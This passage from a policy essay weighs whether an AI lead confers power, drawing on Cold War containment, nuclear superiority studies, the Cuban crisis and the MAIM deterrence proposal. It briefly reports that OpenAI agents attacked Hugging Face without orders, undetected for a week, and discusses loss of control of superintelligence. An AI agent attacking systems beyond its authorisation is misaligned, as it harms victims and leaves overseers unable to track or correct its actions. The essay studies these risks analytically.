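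This would shorten the delay, but perhaps by less than it seems. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the forty years of electrification were spent as follows: ten building equipment, twenty training people and ten reorganising their work. If AI needs no new equipment and cuts training time by nine-tenths, but reorganising takes as long as before, the delay is still twelve years. To cut it to weeks, AI would also have to replace the organisations that are slow to change, or do without them.

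The evidence shows that ordinary businesses have adopted AI quickly but with small effects. About 40 per cent of American and European firms were using AI roughly three years after OpenAI released ChatGPT, far faster than factories took up electricity. But Klaassen and McDonald also cite a report from MIT that 95 per cent of AI projects in the United States had no measurable effect on profit or loss. Computers similarly had little measurable effect on productivity in 1987, although today's AI can do much more than the systems used in those projects.

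Adoption may be faster in AI research itself, which Amodei says AI is already speeding up. He has an interest in saying so, but one would expect AI companies to adopt AI fastest, since their work is software and their staff know the tools well. If he is right, Ding's argument is weaker, because AI could become much more capable without waiting for other industries to adopt it. Arbel and Tokson doubt that the gains would last. They expect diminishing returns, as shortages of hardware and electricity slow the leader and rivals begin to use AI in the same way.

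Hacking is the best evidence that a new capability can be useful immediately. Anthropic reports that Firefox's makers got results from Mythos in their first month of using it, and the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face didn't need anyone to adopt them. Finding software flaws seems to be more like the submarine than electricity, because a small group with the right tool can do it without reorganising a whole industry.

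But the repairs can take far longer to reach hospitals and power stations than to reach browsers. A six-month lead is therefore worth a lot to an expert team looking for flaws, but much less to an army that needs years to retrain its officers. A lead in models can decide who holds power only if AI replaces much of that slow work or some narrow use of AI is powerful enough to defeat a rival by itself.

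The best test of the two views is how long ordinary organisations take to get results from AI once it can do a job without help. Suppose a model can run military supply by 2028. If ordinary units are better supplied within a year, and a country with a model six months newer does clearly better than its rival, Anthropic is right about the value of a lead. If countries with equally good models still get very different results in 2038, depending on their staff and organisation, Ding is right. An early sign will be whether hospitals and power companies fix the flaws that AI finds in their systems within weeks, as Firefox's developers did, or leave them open for years.

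## What containment and nuclear superiority gained the United States

The atomic bomb is probably the closest example of an invention that could defeat a rival without first spreading through a whole economy. The United States was the only country with the bomb from 1945 to 1949, and it kept a large advantage in nuclear weapons for about twenty years after that. Over those years, American officials came to treat lasting superiority as a policy goal.

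### From containment to superiority

Containment was the policy of stopping the spread of Soviet power by steady counter-pressure, short of war. The diplomat George Kennan (1947) named it in a *Foreign Affairs* article signed "X", which called for "long-term, patient but firm and vigilant containment of Russian expansive tendencies". He thought Soviet leaders believed history was on their side, so they were in no hurry and would retreat when they met firm resistance. If the West held out for ten or fifteen years, he thought, the strain might lead to "the breakup or the gradual mellowing of Soviet power".

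Kennan was confident partly because Russia was "by far the weaker party". But he warned against "threats or blustering", since public threats could leave Soviet leaders unable to back down. He also wanted the United States to show that it could manage its own affairs, because Communists everywhere expected capitalism to decay.

Kennan didn't say what kind of counter-force he meant. The columnist Walter Lippmann took him to mean armies and called the policy a "strategic monstrosity" that the country could not sustain. According to *Uncontained*, Kennan complained in his memoirs that he had not meant containment in a purely military sense. Milestone Documents' *The Sources of Soviet Conduct*, a commentary on the article, supports him: he wanted mainly political and economic pressure, applied where it would do most good. The United States Institute of Peace (USIP) adds that he saw the key task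 as keeping the Kremlin from gaining "a preponderance of power in Eurasia", and wanted to rebuild Western Europe, western Germany and Japan. Denying the Soviet Union dominance was a more modest aim than securing it for the United States.

American policy soon went further. The Soviet takeover of Eastern Europe and the blockade of Berlin had already shocked President Truman when, in late 1949, the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb and Mao Zedong won in China, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Nitze’s “Bludgeon”* (2004) recounts. Secretary of State Dean Acheson asked Paul Nitze, Kennan's successor as head of the State Department's planning staff, to review policy. Acheson chose him partly because he expected a bold recommendation, according to Teaching American History's *NSC 68*. Nitze's team worked from February to April 1950, according to James Graham Wilson's biography *America’s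 Cold Warrior*, and produced the National Security Council's *NSC 68*.

The team kept the word "containment" but made the policy depend on "superior overall power", which the United States could hold alone or with its allies. Without superior military strength, they wrote, containment was "no more than a policy of bluff". They also argued that a democracy needs a bigger margin than a dictatorship, which can act secretly and quickly. Because a democracy has to debate in the open, it can't safely "operate on a narrow margin of strength". American officials now say much the same about AI when they ask for the largest possible lead.

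The team's own figures, for 1948 to 1950, show how far ahead the West already was:

| | United States and European allies | Soviet Union and its satellites |
|---|---|---|
| Population | 322 million | 273 million |
| Total output | $334 billion | $86 billion |
| Steel | 112 million tons | 31 million tons |
| Electric power | 480 billion kWh | 97 billion kWh |
| Motor vehicles | 5.9 million | 0.5 million |

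Nitze's team worried that the Soviet Union was turning more of its smaller economy into military strength. The Soviet Union spent 13.8 per cent of its resources on defence, against 6.5 per cent for the United States, and used nearly twice as much steel for military purposes. These percentages still put American spending at about $16 billion, against about $9 billion for the Soviet Union. The team argued that Soviet money went further because Soviet soldiers and civilians lived so poorly.

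NSC 68, drafted by Nitze's team, was also meant to persuade. Acheson later admitted that its purpose was to "bludgeon the mass mind of 'top government'". It called the Kremlin "inescapably militant", whereas Kennan had described patient opponents who knew when to retreat. The Future of Freedom Foundation, a libertarian group that opposes American intervention abroad, cites a history according to which Kennan was "dead set" against the document and saw no need for a massive build-up. He lost the argument when North Korea invaded the South in June 1950. Truman's military budget requests rose from about $13 billion before the war to more than $60 billion.

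### Preponderance with and without a rival

The historian Melvyn Leffler argues in *A Preponderance of Power* (1992) that American officials sought superiority well before NSC 68. In the first years after the war, few of them expected a Soviet attack, but they feared that hunger and disorder would bring Communists to power in Western Europe and Japan and give Moscow control of those countries' industry and skilled workers. They responded with aid and alliances, which tied that industry to the United States and made the Soviet Union feel less safe. In trying to prevent Soviet preponderance, the United States gradually became preponderant itself. Leffler thinks the officials were prudent in Europe and Japan but foolish in poorer countries, where they mistook local revolts for Soviet gains.

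By 1952 Nitze's staff were stating the aim openly: "To seek less than preponderant power would be to opt for defeat." Nitze stayed committed to that aim for decades. According to *America's Cold Warrior*, he thought that Americans could pay much higher taxes for their security, and that elections every two and four years made superiority harder to preserve.

The aim outlasted the Soviet Union. In March 1992 newspapers obtained a draft of the Defense Planning Guidance, which the Pentagon uses to set its priorities. The draft stated, "Our first objective is to prevent the re-emergence of a new rival", and called for discouraging even friendly industrial countries from challenging American leadership. After an outcry, the Pentagon rewrote it to put more weight on cooperation. But President George W. Bush's National Security Strategy of 2002 revived the idea. It called for forces "strong enough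 to dissuade potential adversaries from pursuing a military build-up" in the hope of matching or overtaking the United States.

Nitze wanted the United States to keep its superiority over the Soviet Union until the Soviet Union changed. The officials of 1992 and 2002 wanted superiority to prevent any such enemy from appearing, a goal with no end point. The policy also failed to dissuade China from building up its forces, and China has increased its military spending every year since the mid-1990s. American strength may still have discouraged China from using those forces, but that is harder to show.

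### Four years with the only bomb

In 1945 people who knew the American atomic programme well disagreed about how long the monopoly would last. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, thought the Soviet Union might need twenty years. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, the scientists who oversaw the research for the government, had written in 1944 that any country with good scientific resources could reach America's position in three or four years. The scientists' estimate was more accurate because they knew most of the physics was public. Groves counted on secrecy and had a low opinion of Soviet industry.

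The government's estimates didn't improve much with time. In July 1949 the CIA thought the Soviet Union would most probably have a bomb in mid-1953, and in mid-1950 at the earliest. It tested one on 29 August 1949. Stalin had set up a crash programme within two weeks of the attack on Hiroshima, and spies at the American laboratory in Los Alamos had supplied a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. A leader can therefore badly misjudge a rival's progress even when it knows what the rival is trying to build.

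For most of the four years, the monopoly was also weaker than it looked. The United States had 9 bombs in 1946, 13 in 1947 and about 50 in 1948. In May 1949, a committee of the Joint Chiefs of Staff reported that an atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities would not defeat the Soviet Union. Military planners wrote this assumption into their war plan, according to Holloway, a historian of the Soviet bomb. A year later, in NSC 68, Nitze's team still doubted that such an attack would stop the Soviet army from occupying Western Europe.

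The American nuclear monopoly didn't prevent Stalin from imposing Communist governments on Eastern Europe. His army was already there, and the last takeover, in Czechoslovakia, came in February 1948, 18 months before the first Soviet atomic test. Four months after that takeover, Stalin closed the roads and railways into West Berlin. Truman sent B-29 bombers to Britain, as if to threaten an atomic attack, but the planes had no equipment for carrying atomic bombs. The Americans and British supplied West Berlin by air until Stalin lifted the blockade in May 1949.

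Stalin could have ordered his forces to shoot down the transport planes but didn't, perhaps because he feared the bomb. He may also have wanted to avoid another war so soon after one that had killed more than 20 million of his people and left the rest, in Kennan's words, "physically and spiritually tired". The monopoly might have saved Western Europe from invasion, or Stalin might never have meant to invade. The events fit both explanations, as they usually do when deterrence seems to work.

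It is clearer that the monopoly didn't force Stalin to give anything back. Nitze's team explained in NSC 68 that the United States was "not prepared to threaten the use of our present atomic superiority" to make the Soviet Union accept agreements. Truman's government tried to negotiate international control of atomic energy and failed. Soviet leaders could see that Americans would be very reluctant to start an atomic war over Poland, so a threat to do so would have had little force.

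### The temptation to act before a lead closes

Some Americans wanted to fight the Soviet Union while the United States still had the advantage. If a war would do the United States 30 units of damage now and 200 after the Soviet Union had built a large arsenal (the numbers are invented), waiting is worse on average whenever the chance of a later war is above 15 per cent. This threshold falls as the later damage grows relative to the earlier damage. By this reasoning, people who think a war is inevitable will always conclude that it should start now.

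In August 1950 the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, said in a speech that the country should be willing to secure peace even by "instituting a war". The administration disowned the speech. A few days later the air force suspended the head of its war college, General Orvil Anderson, after he told a reporter that he could destroy Russia's atomic bases in a week if ordered to.

Nitze's team took the idea seriously enough to examine it as one of four possible policies, along with isolation, carrying on as before and a rapid build-up. They rejected it in NSC 68 for several reasons:

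- An atomic attack alone would not make the Kremlin surrender, and its army could still overrun most of Europe and Asia.
- Many Americans would find a surprise attack repugnant, and even more people abroad would.
- Victory would leave the United States with the enormous job of restoring order, and would hardly settle the contest of ideas.

The first reason holds only while the lead is too small to be decisive. A country that could disarm its rival in one blow would lose its best practical argument against doing so and would have to rely on the moral one. This is a problem for people who want the largest possible lead in any technology.

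Nitze's team also feared what the Soviet Union might do when it caught up. They expected it to be able to do grave damage to American cities by 1954, and thought it might then be tempted "to strike swiftly and with stealth". They wrote in NSC 68 that two large arsenals facing each other could be "an incitement to war", and they recommended a build-up partly to postpone the dangerous date. They also hoped that if America built a hydrogen bomb first, it could put more pressure on the Soviet Union "for the time being". America tested one first, in November 1952. Nine months later the Soviet Union tested a weapon that used some of the same principles, and in November 1955 it tested a full equivalent.

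In a 1989 article of that name, the historian Marc Trachtenberg called America's atomic advantage in these years a "wasting asset". He argues that worry about losing it extended beyond a few indiscreet officers and affected policy at the highest level. In his account, American leaders avoided a wider war in Korea in 1950 and 1951 partly because they felt too weak to risk one, and became more willing to escalate once the military build-up had restored their advantage. In 1953 President Eisenhower wondered in a private memorandum whether duty to future generations might require America to "initiate war at the most propitious moment". His government formally rejected preventive war in 1954.

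American leaders also considered acting early against other rivals. In 1963 and 1964 officials studied an attack on China's nuclear facilities, and decided against it before China's first test. The 2002 strategy combined the aim of unmatched strength with a promise to act against threats before they had fully formed, and six months later the United States invaded Iraq to remove weapons that turned out not to exist. American leaders usually resisted the temptation to act early, but two presidents considered it against nuclear rivals, and a third did it against a much weaker country.

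### Whether the larger arsenal wins a crisis

Once both countries could retaliate, neither could expect to win a nuclear war without suffering unbearable damage. Scholars still disagree about whether the country with more weapons had an advantage in a crisis. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) summarises the argument that it did, which is that the weaker side has more reason to give way because it knows it would fare worse in a nuclear war. The political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press say that both superpowers understood "the benefits of nuclear primacy" and were unwilling to fall behind. Suh (2023), in *Nuclear balance and the initiation of nuclear crises*, calls this view the nuclear competition school.

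A simple model shows what the two sides disagree about. In a crisis, each government can give way and lose whatever is at stake, or stand firm and run some risk of nuclear war. It does better to stand firm as long as

risk of war × cost of war < value of the stake

so the most risk it will accept is the stake divided by the cost of war. The government that will accept more risk should win. In these invented examples, the United States always values the stake at 10:

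| Situation | Cost of war to the US | Most risk the US accepts | Soviet stake | Cost of war to the Soviet Union | Most risk the Soviet Union accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US far ahead, equal stakes | 40 | 25% | 10 | 100 | 10% |
| US far ahead, Soviet Union cares more | 40 | 25% | 30 | 100 | 30% |
| Both devastated, equal stakes | 95 | 10.5% | 10 | 100 | 10% |
| Both devastated, Soviet Union cares slightly more | 95 | 10.5% | 12 | 100 | 12% |

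The United States wins the first crisis comfortably because of its superiority, though a much more determined opponent can still beat it. In the last two rows, war would devastate both countries, and a slight difference in how much each cares about the outcome is enough to change which one wins.

In *Why Nuclear Superiority Doesn't Matter* (1979), the political scientist Robert Jervis argued that extra warheads had little value in the Cold War because neither side could protect its cities, and more warheads would not reduce the damage it would suffer. The outcome of a crisis would then depend on which side cared more and was more willing to take risks, which usually favours the side defending what it already has. Jervis recognised that leaders might behave differently if they mistakenly believed that superiority mattered.

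Kroenig (2013), in *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve*, tested the opposite view, that nuclear superiority helps a country prevail in a crisis. He divided 20 crises between nuclear powers from 1945 to 2001 into 52 observations, each recording how one country fared against one opponent. He used regression to test whether having more warheads was associated with success, after allowing for factors such as conventional strength and how close the crisis was to home. The side with more warheads reached its basic goals a little over half the time, compared with about one time in six for the side with fewer. In *Debating the Benefits of Nuclear Superiority for Crisis Bargaining, Part IV*, Kroenig says his theory explains why superiority helps even when both countries can retaliate.

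In *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* (2013), Sechser and Fuhrmann studied compellence, the use of threats to change what another state is already doing rather than to deter it from acting. They argued that such threats work best when the state making them could take what it wants by force, or could carry out the threat without suffering much itself. Nuclear weapons are poorly suited to both purposes, since they destroy what their owner wants to seize and bring terrible consequences on any state that uses them.

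Their data covered more than 200 compellent threats between 1918 and 2001. The Arms Control Association's *The Limited Power of Nuclear Threats*, a review of their later book, reports the results for 210 threats. Nuclear states succeeded 20 per cent of the time and other states 32 per cent. Nuclear states that threatened a country without nuclear weapons succeeded only 16 per cent of the time. One of the failures was an American demand to North Vietnam in 1964.

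Both studies have weaknesses. Kroenig's 52 observations contain much less information than 52 separate crises would, because one side's victory is usually the other's defeat. Higgins, Huff and Strezhnev reanalysed his data in *Survivability Not Superiority* and found that a country's chances of winning a crisis depended more on whether its weapons could survive an attack than on whether it had more of them. They also warned against drawing any strong conclusions from such a small sample.

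Sechser and Fuhrmann's sample is larger, but nuclear states account for only 10 of the successes. Their success rate of 20 per cent implies that they made about 50 threats, so the gap of 12 percentage points between them and other states could be due to chance. The data are better evidence that nuclear weapons give no large advantage than that they give a disadvantage.

A greater problem is that states choose when to make threats. A powerful state may demand a whole province where a weak one would ask for a single town. If each succeeds half the time, the powerful state gains far more, but their success rates are the same. Other countries may also give way to a nuclear power before it has to threaten them, and these successes don't appear in the data. *Standoffs*, a chapter in Sechser and Fuhrmann's book, acknowledges the common argument that nuclear weapons give leverage without anyone mentioning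 them. Sechser and Fuhrmann tried to correct for selection, but reviewers in H-Diplo/ISSF's *Roundtable XI-15* were not fully satisfied. One pointed out that ambitious or threatened states are more likely to build nuclear weapons, which could distort any comparison with other states.

*Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats* (Downes and Glaser, 2026) argues that both camps have neglected this problem. If governments can see a crisis coming and stay out of it, those that go ahead anyway will tend to be well matched, so the size of their arsenals won't predict the winner. If a threat takes a government by surprise, it has no chance to stay out, and a large nuclear advantage should help the state making the threat. An earlier draft, *Compelling with the Bomb* (2024), put the success rate of nuclear compellence at 30 per cent. *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (Bell and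 Macdonald, 2019) explains the conflicting results differently. It argues that crises work differently depending on how strong the incentive to strike first is and how well leaders can control escalation, so a study's answer depends on which crises it includes.

The two main studies also count different things. Kroenig includes countries that successfully defended what they had, while Sechser and Fuhrmann count only demands for a change. Nuclear superiority may therefore help a country hold its position but not improve it. Neither study proves this, but it would explain both results, and it fits what happened in Berlin. Between 1958 and 1961 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, repeatedly demanded that Western troops leave the city, which his army surrounded. America had far more nuclear weapons, and the troops stayed. But its superiority didn't prevent the Berlin Wall from going up in August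 1961, and American leaders made no serious attempt to have it taken down.

### Cuba, 1962

In October 1962 American spy planes photographed Soviet missile sites under construction in Cuba. President Kennedy announced a naval blockade on 22 October and demanded that the Soviet Union remove the missiles. Six days later Khrushchev agreed. In return Kennedy promised publicly not to invade Cuba, and privately to withdraw American Jupiter missiles from Turkey.

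The United States had more than 25,000 nuclear warheads at the time and the Soviet Union about 3,300. The ratio was higher for strategic weapons, those that could reach the other country's homeland. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, later put the American total at 5,000 and the Soviet one at 300, an advantage of about 17 to one. No other crisis in which both sides could strike back offered a more favourable test of numerical superiority.

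Kroenig argues that the United States won because Khrushchev had more to fear from a nuclear war. Some of Kennedy's military advisers thought so too. General Maxwell Taylor, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote during the crisis that America had the strategic advantage and that this was "no time to run scared". Downes and Glaser's theory may also help explain the outcome, since Khrushchev had hoped to finish the missile sites in secret and Kennedy's demand came when he was only halfway through.

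McNamara drew the opposite lesson. A surprise attack that destroyed 95 per cent of those 300 Soviet weapons would have left 15, each able to destroy a city. Kennedy could not count on destroying even that many, so he chose a blockade over the air strikes that Taylor and others wanted, and he traded away the missiles in Turkey. In 1982 McNamara and five other former advisers wrote in *Time* that nuclear superiority "was not in our view a critical factor". They credited America's conventional forces, which controlled the sea around Cuba and could have invaded the island.

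The advisers had reasons to play down nuclear weapons in 1982, when some of them were campaigning against a new arms build-up. But they were right that America had two advantages in the Caribbean, and we can't tell from the crisis which advantage moved Khrushchev. It is also disputable whether the crisis was a success for compellence, because Kennedy was both demanding that the Soviet Union remove its missiles and resisting a Soviet attempt to change the existing situation. A reviewer in H-Diplo/ISSF used Cuba as an example of how arbitrary it can be to say which side is the challenger.

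American superiority had also helped to cause the crisis. A year earlier, Kennedy's government had publicly announced how far ahead it was. Khrushchev wanted to protect Cuba, but he also saw a cheap way to narrow the gap. The 40 launchers he planned to put there would have roughly doubled the number of Soviet missiles that could reach the United States. The American lead may have made him more willing to withdraw the missiles, but it had also given him more reason to send them.

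Soviet leaders believed that their nuclear inferiority had hurt them. After the Cuban missile crisis, the diplomat Vasily Kuznetsov told an American negotiator that the United States would never be able to do this to them again. The Soviet Union then built up its arsenal, and by the late 1970s it had more warheads than the United States. American planners never quite accepted the loss of their lead. *In Search of Superiority* (Njolstad 1994) sums up US nuclear policy throughout the Cold War as "a continuous search for superiority".

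Containment outlasted nuclear superiority. The Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, 44 years after Kennan's article, largely from the internal weaknesses he had described. It still had more warheads than the United States, which had lost its nuclear superiority more than ten years earlier. That superiority may have helped America and its allies through the dangerous early decades, but their lasting advantage was the one in Nitze's table, an economy several times the size of the Soviet Union's.

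## Where the comparison with nuclear deterrence breaks down

Once the United States and the Soviet Union could each retaliate after a nuclear attack, neither could use its arsenal to conquer the other. People who write about AI often borrow from this history, but they use it to support very different policies:

| Comparison | What its users want to prove |
|---|---|
| A Manhattan Project for AI | A government that spends enough can build a decisive technology before its rivals |
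| Chips as enriched uranium | Governments can limit a dangerous technology by controlling the scarce material it needs |
| Selling chips to a rival as selling it bombs | No commercial gain could justify the sale |
| Mutual deterrence | Rivals that can each do the other unbearable harm will both hold back |

Advocates of a Manhattan Project for AI want a monopoly, while advocates of mutual deterrence want nobody to have one. The original project produced a monopoly that lasted four years. An AI project would start about six months ahead of a rival that already builds similar systems. It would also have no clear endpoint. The test in New Mexico showed that the bomb worked, but nobody can say in advance which AI system will be decisive.

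Comparing the sale of AI chips to the sale of bombs exaggerates the danger. A bomb is only a weapon and its buyer can use it at once, whereas a chip becomes dangerous only in a data centre with many other chips and the engineers and software to run them. The same chip can also help to design medicines. A government may still have good reasons to refuse the sale, but it has to weigh them against the harmless uses.

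### What made nuclear deterrence work

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney list the features of nuclear weapons that made retaliation almost certain and an attack therefore pointless. AI has some of these features only in part and lacks others.

In nuclear deterrence, governments could see most of the forces that threatened them. A nuclear test leaves traces in the air and the ground, and satellites can photograph missile silos. AI data centres are also easy to see, because they are huge and give off a lot of heat, but a photograph doesn't show how capable the models inside are. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which it had built with much less infrastructure than leading American developers used. Senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said the model had surprised them, according to AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence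 Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). Even testers with access to a model can disagree by months about how advanced it is, as they did over DeepSeek's V4 Pro.

Nuclear deterrence also had a clear threshold. A country could build missiles for years without provoking an attack, but everyone knew that launching them would bring retaliation. AI improves in small steps, and a government that tolerated last month's model has little reason to go to war over this month's. A rival should fear recursive self-improvement most, yet even Amodei could date its beginnings only to about the summer of 2026.

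Nuclear missiles on submarines give a country a second-strike capability, but it isn't clear what the equivalent would be for AI. If an enemy destroys a country's data centres, the country can't use them to hit back, though it keeps any nuclear weapons it had. Wildeford and Delaney leave open whether AI-driven attacks could overcome a rival's defences and whether a counter-attack would work. Secrecy makes this harder to judge. An army can parade its missiles, but a government that reveals how it would break into a rival's computers gives the rival a chance to fix the vulnerabilities.

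It is usually obvious who fired a ballistic missile. An attacker using AI could imitate another country's methods and coding style, and even the owner of an AI system may not know what it has done. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July 2026, but OpenAI didn't discover that they were probably responsible until 20 July. If they had attacked a Chinese power company instead, the Chinese government would have had a week to decide what the attack meant before OpenAI could explain it.

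Only nine countries have nuclear weapons, eighty years after the first test. But AI Frontiers counts at least a dozen laboratories developing frontier AI in the United States alone, and anyone can download the best Chinese models. The political scientist James Fearon, a contributor to *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), worries most about this spread. He expects AI to help individuals and small groups make biological and chemical weapons. Deterrence between Washington and Beijing does not stop such attackers, because they have no territory to lose.

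Finally, nuclear weapons don't act by themselves. Rendall and colleagues note that the Soviet Union built a "dead hand" system that could automate the decision to launch, but no warhead has ever attacked without orders, whereas OpenAI's agents have. Ballard Spahr (2026), an American law firm, notes that no court has yet decided how the main US law against hacking applies to frontier AI models. The nearest precedents concern simpler software, such as a 1991 case in which an appeals court upheld the conviction of a man whose program had copied itself across university, government and military computers. A court can hold a person or company responsible for an accident like this, but a foreign government would first have to believe it was an accident.

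### How MAIM is supposed to work

The best-known attempt to apply deterrence to AI is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed it in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then running Scale AI, a company that supplies data for training models. The name echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War situation in which neither superpower could attack the other and survive. Their argument has five steps:

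1. A country that alone had superintelligence could invent new weapons much faster than anyone else, and might even find a way to prevent nuclear retaliation.
2. If the country lost control of its superintelligence, the result could be just as deadly for everyone else.
3. Its rivals' survival is therefore at risk whether the project succeeds or fails.
4. The rivals are able to disable the project, because it needs enormous data centres and scarce chips, and AI companies have poor security.
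5. Every government can work this out, so none will dare to make a bid for a monopoly.

A country's promise not to use AI to dominate others would not reassure its rivals much. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think preventive war is particularly plausible when a country cannot make that commitment credible.

MAIM threatens a country's AI project rather than its cities. Rivals would start with covert sabotage, move on to open cyberattacks and then attack data centres with conventional weapons. If all this failed, they could threaten targets unrelated to AI. Escalating in steps gives the other side several chances to back down.

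As an example of what would trigger an attack, Hendrycks gives thousands of AI systems doing AI research without human involvement, which he calls an intelligence recursion. He thinks it would take months to produce superintelligence this way, so a rival could notice and interrupt it. Ordinary progress, such as a company's staff using AI to help with their research, is not supposed to trigger an attack.

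MAIM should be stable because no government wants to spend a fortune on a project its rivals will wreck. If the threat works, nobody has to carry it out, and both sides have a reason to negotiate instead. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to strengthen the arrangement by discussing what they would find intolerable and finding ways to check each other's projects. They also suggest building data centres far from cities, so an attack on one would kill fewer people.

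MAIM conflicts with the goal of holding the largest possible lead, because it makes a lead most dangerous when it becomes big enough to be decisive. Rivals may tolerate a six-month lead while AI improves steadily, but not once AI begins to improve itself. Hendrycks and colleagues still want the United States to compete and not fall behind. They object to an American Manhattan Project because it assumes other countries would accept a monopoly, and they think "states will not sit by quietly". Katzke and Futerman cite the same danger as a reason not to race, while MAIM's supporters hope to use it to keep the peace.

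Whether the threat would deter anyone depends on how well sabotage works. Suppose that winning is worth W to a government, a failed bid costs it C, and sabotage stops the bid with probability *p*. The bid is then worth (1 − *p*)W − *p*C on average, so the government should hold back only if *p* is greater than W / (W + C). These numbers are invented:

| Value of winning | Cost of a failed bid | How likely sabotage must be to succeed |
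|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 83% |
| 1,000 | 20 | 98% |
| 1,000 | 500 | 67% |

As the prize grows, sabotage has to become almost perfectly reliable to deter an attempt. A much heavier punishment for trying lowers the required reliability again, as in the bottom row.

David Abecassis makes this objection, without the algebra, in *Refining MAIM* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI shares the fear of superintelligence, but Abecassis thinks sabotage would only delay it, because developers can restart from an earlier copy of a damaged model. In war games he has seen, the United States and China sabotaged each other's projects and both carried on more slowly. To deter a government that believes its survival is at stake, a rival would need to threaten much more than that government's AI project, which means risking a wider war. Abecassis adds that leaders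 often dislike risk, so they might hold back even when the gamble looks good on average.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that MAIM can be useful even if a rival refuses to stop. The rival would have to spend money and time on protecting its project, and it would reveal its intentions by ignoring repeated warnings. A delay may also be enough to change the result. A country that is six months ahead loses its lead if sabotage delays it by six months.

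### The dispute over MAIM

Jason Ross Arnold, writing in AI Frontiers, thinks governments would be bad at recognising a bid for dominance. He imagines the United States seeing China stockpile chips for an ordinary national cloud service and mistaking this for a superintelligence project. The United States could also miss a real project that relied on a new method rather than a large number of chips. Each government would know that the other might attack because of such a mistake, and so might attack first.

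False alarms could outnumber real ones even if intelligence were good, because real bids for dominance would be rare. Suppose there is a 2 per cent chance that a rival is making a bid in a given year. Intelligence agencies detect 90 per cent of real bids, but they also report a bid in 10 per cent of the years when there isn't one (the numbers are invented). The chance that an alarm is real is then

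(0.02 × 0.9) / (0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.1) ≈ 16%

Cutting false reports from 10 per cent to 1 per cent would raise this to 65 per cent. A government trying to avoid an unnecessary war would therefore gain a great deal from better inspections and very little from better methods of sabotage.

Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor intelligence could start a war, but they blame the race to superintelligence rather than MAIM. They argue that spy agencies will watch rival AI projects and prepare to disrupt them with or without MAIM, and that MAIM would make this less dangerous by adding warnings, discussions and inspections. MIRI's essay points out that this is circular, because governments are supposed to use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections, but without inspections they don't know when to make the threat.

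In her chapter of the RAND volume, Sarah Kreps argues that uncertainty is most dangerous before AGI arrives, so a faster and more open race might be safer than a slow one. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, argues in the same volume that speed makes developers cut corners. Kreps's proposal also depends on competitors being open with each other while they race, and they have strong reasons not to be.

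The critics also doubt that MAIM has a usable red line. Abecassis thinks fully automated research comes too late to serve as the line, since a rival might have only days or weeks to respond. An earlier line would be hard to draw because AI abilities tend to improve together. A model that is better at programming is probably better at AI research too, even if nobody designed it for that. Developers also can't reliably predict what their next model will be able to do, and they often find ways to make a model more capable after training it.

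Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most forecasts give a rival months or years to respond, and that a red line can work without being precise. American generals have suggested that the United States might use nuclear weapons in response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack. Although it is unclear exactly how destructive the attack would have to be, nobody has shut down the American power grid. But the power grid is an easy case, because everyone would notice a national blackout and no foreign government has an innocent reason to cause one. Every AI company, however, has a commercial reason to automate its research.

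Projects may also become harder to attack. Wildeford and Delaney suggest that developers could spread their work across many sites or put data centres underground. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr, a strategist at RAND, says neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that today's data centres are too large and hot to bury easily, and that protecting them would slow research.

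Both sides could be right, since MAIM might work while AI projects are exposed and then fail as they become better protected, which could be just when AI becomes most dangerous. A defender of MAIM, commenting on Wildeford and Delaney's article, suggests that states might agree to keep their computing power in a few vulnerable places. The United States and the Soviet Union made a similar agreement in 1972, limiting their missile defences so that each would remain open to retaliation. But each could still retaliate after an attack, while a country that leaves its AI projects exposed may lose them.

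The most serious objection is that sabotage could lead to war. Wildeford and Delaney note that a 2018 review of American nuclear policy allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, so China might be too frightened to carry out its threat of sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran from developing nuclear weapons. Those efforts are a poor guide to what would happen between the United States and China, because Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

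Mazarr says that MAIM "inverts the true logic" of MAD. The United States and the Soviet Union avoided direct war because neither could gain by striking first, but MAIM requires both sides to be ready to strike first. In an earlier essay, he and two RAND colleagues warned of "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

Hendrycks and Khoja accept that MAIM depends on preemption, and say critics are wrong to judge it by the standards of retaliation. They also say the victim doesn't need to know who sabotaged its project, because the project fails either way. This answers some of the criticism but weakens the case for MAIM in two ways. If MAIM is so different from MAD, the absence of nuclear war since 1945 is hardly evidence that MAIM would work. And a government can't treat sabotage as a warning if it doesn't know who was responsible or thinks its computers merely broke down.

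### Why an AI lead could be different

North Korea has 7 per cent of America's population, a tiny economy and thousands fewer nuclear warheads, yet the United States can't safely invade it and hasn't persuaded it to disarm. A lead in AI might be more useful than America's lead in warheads if it let the stronger country prevent retaliation.

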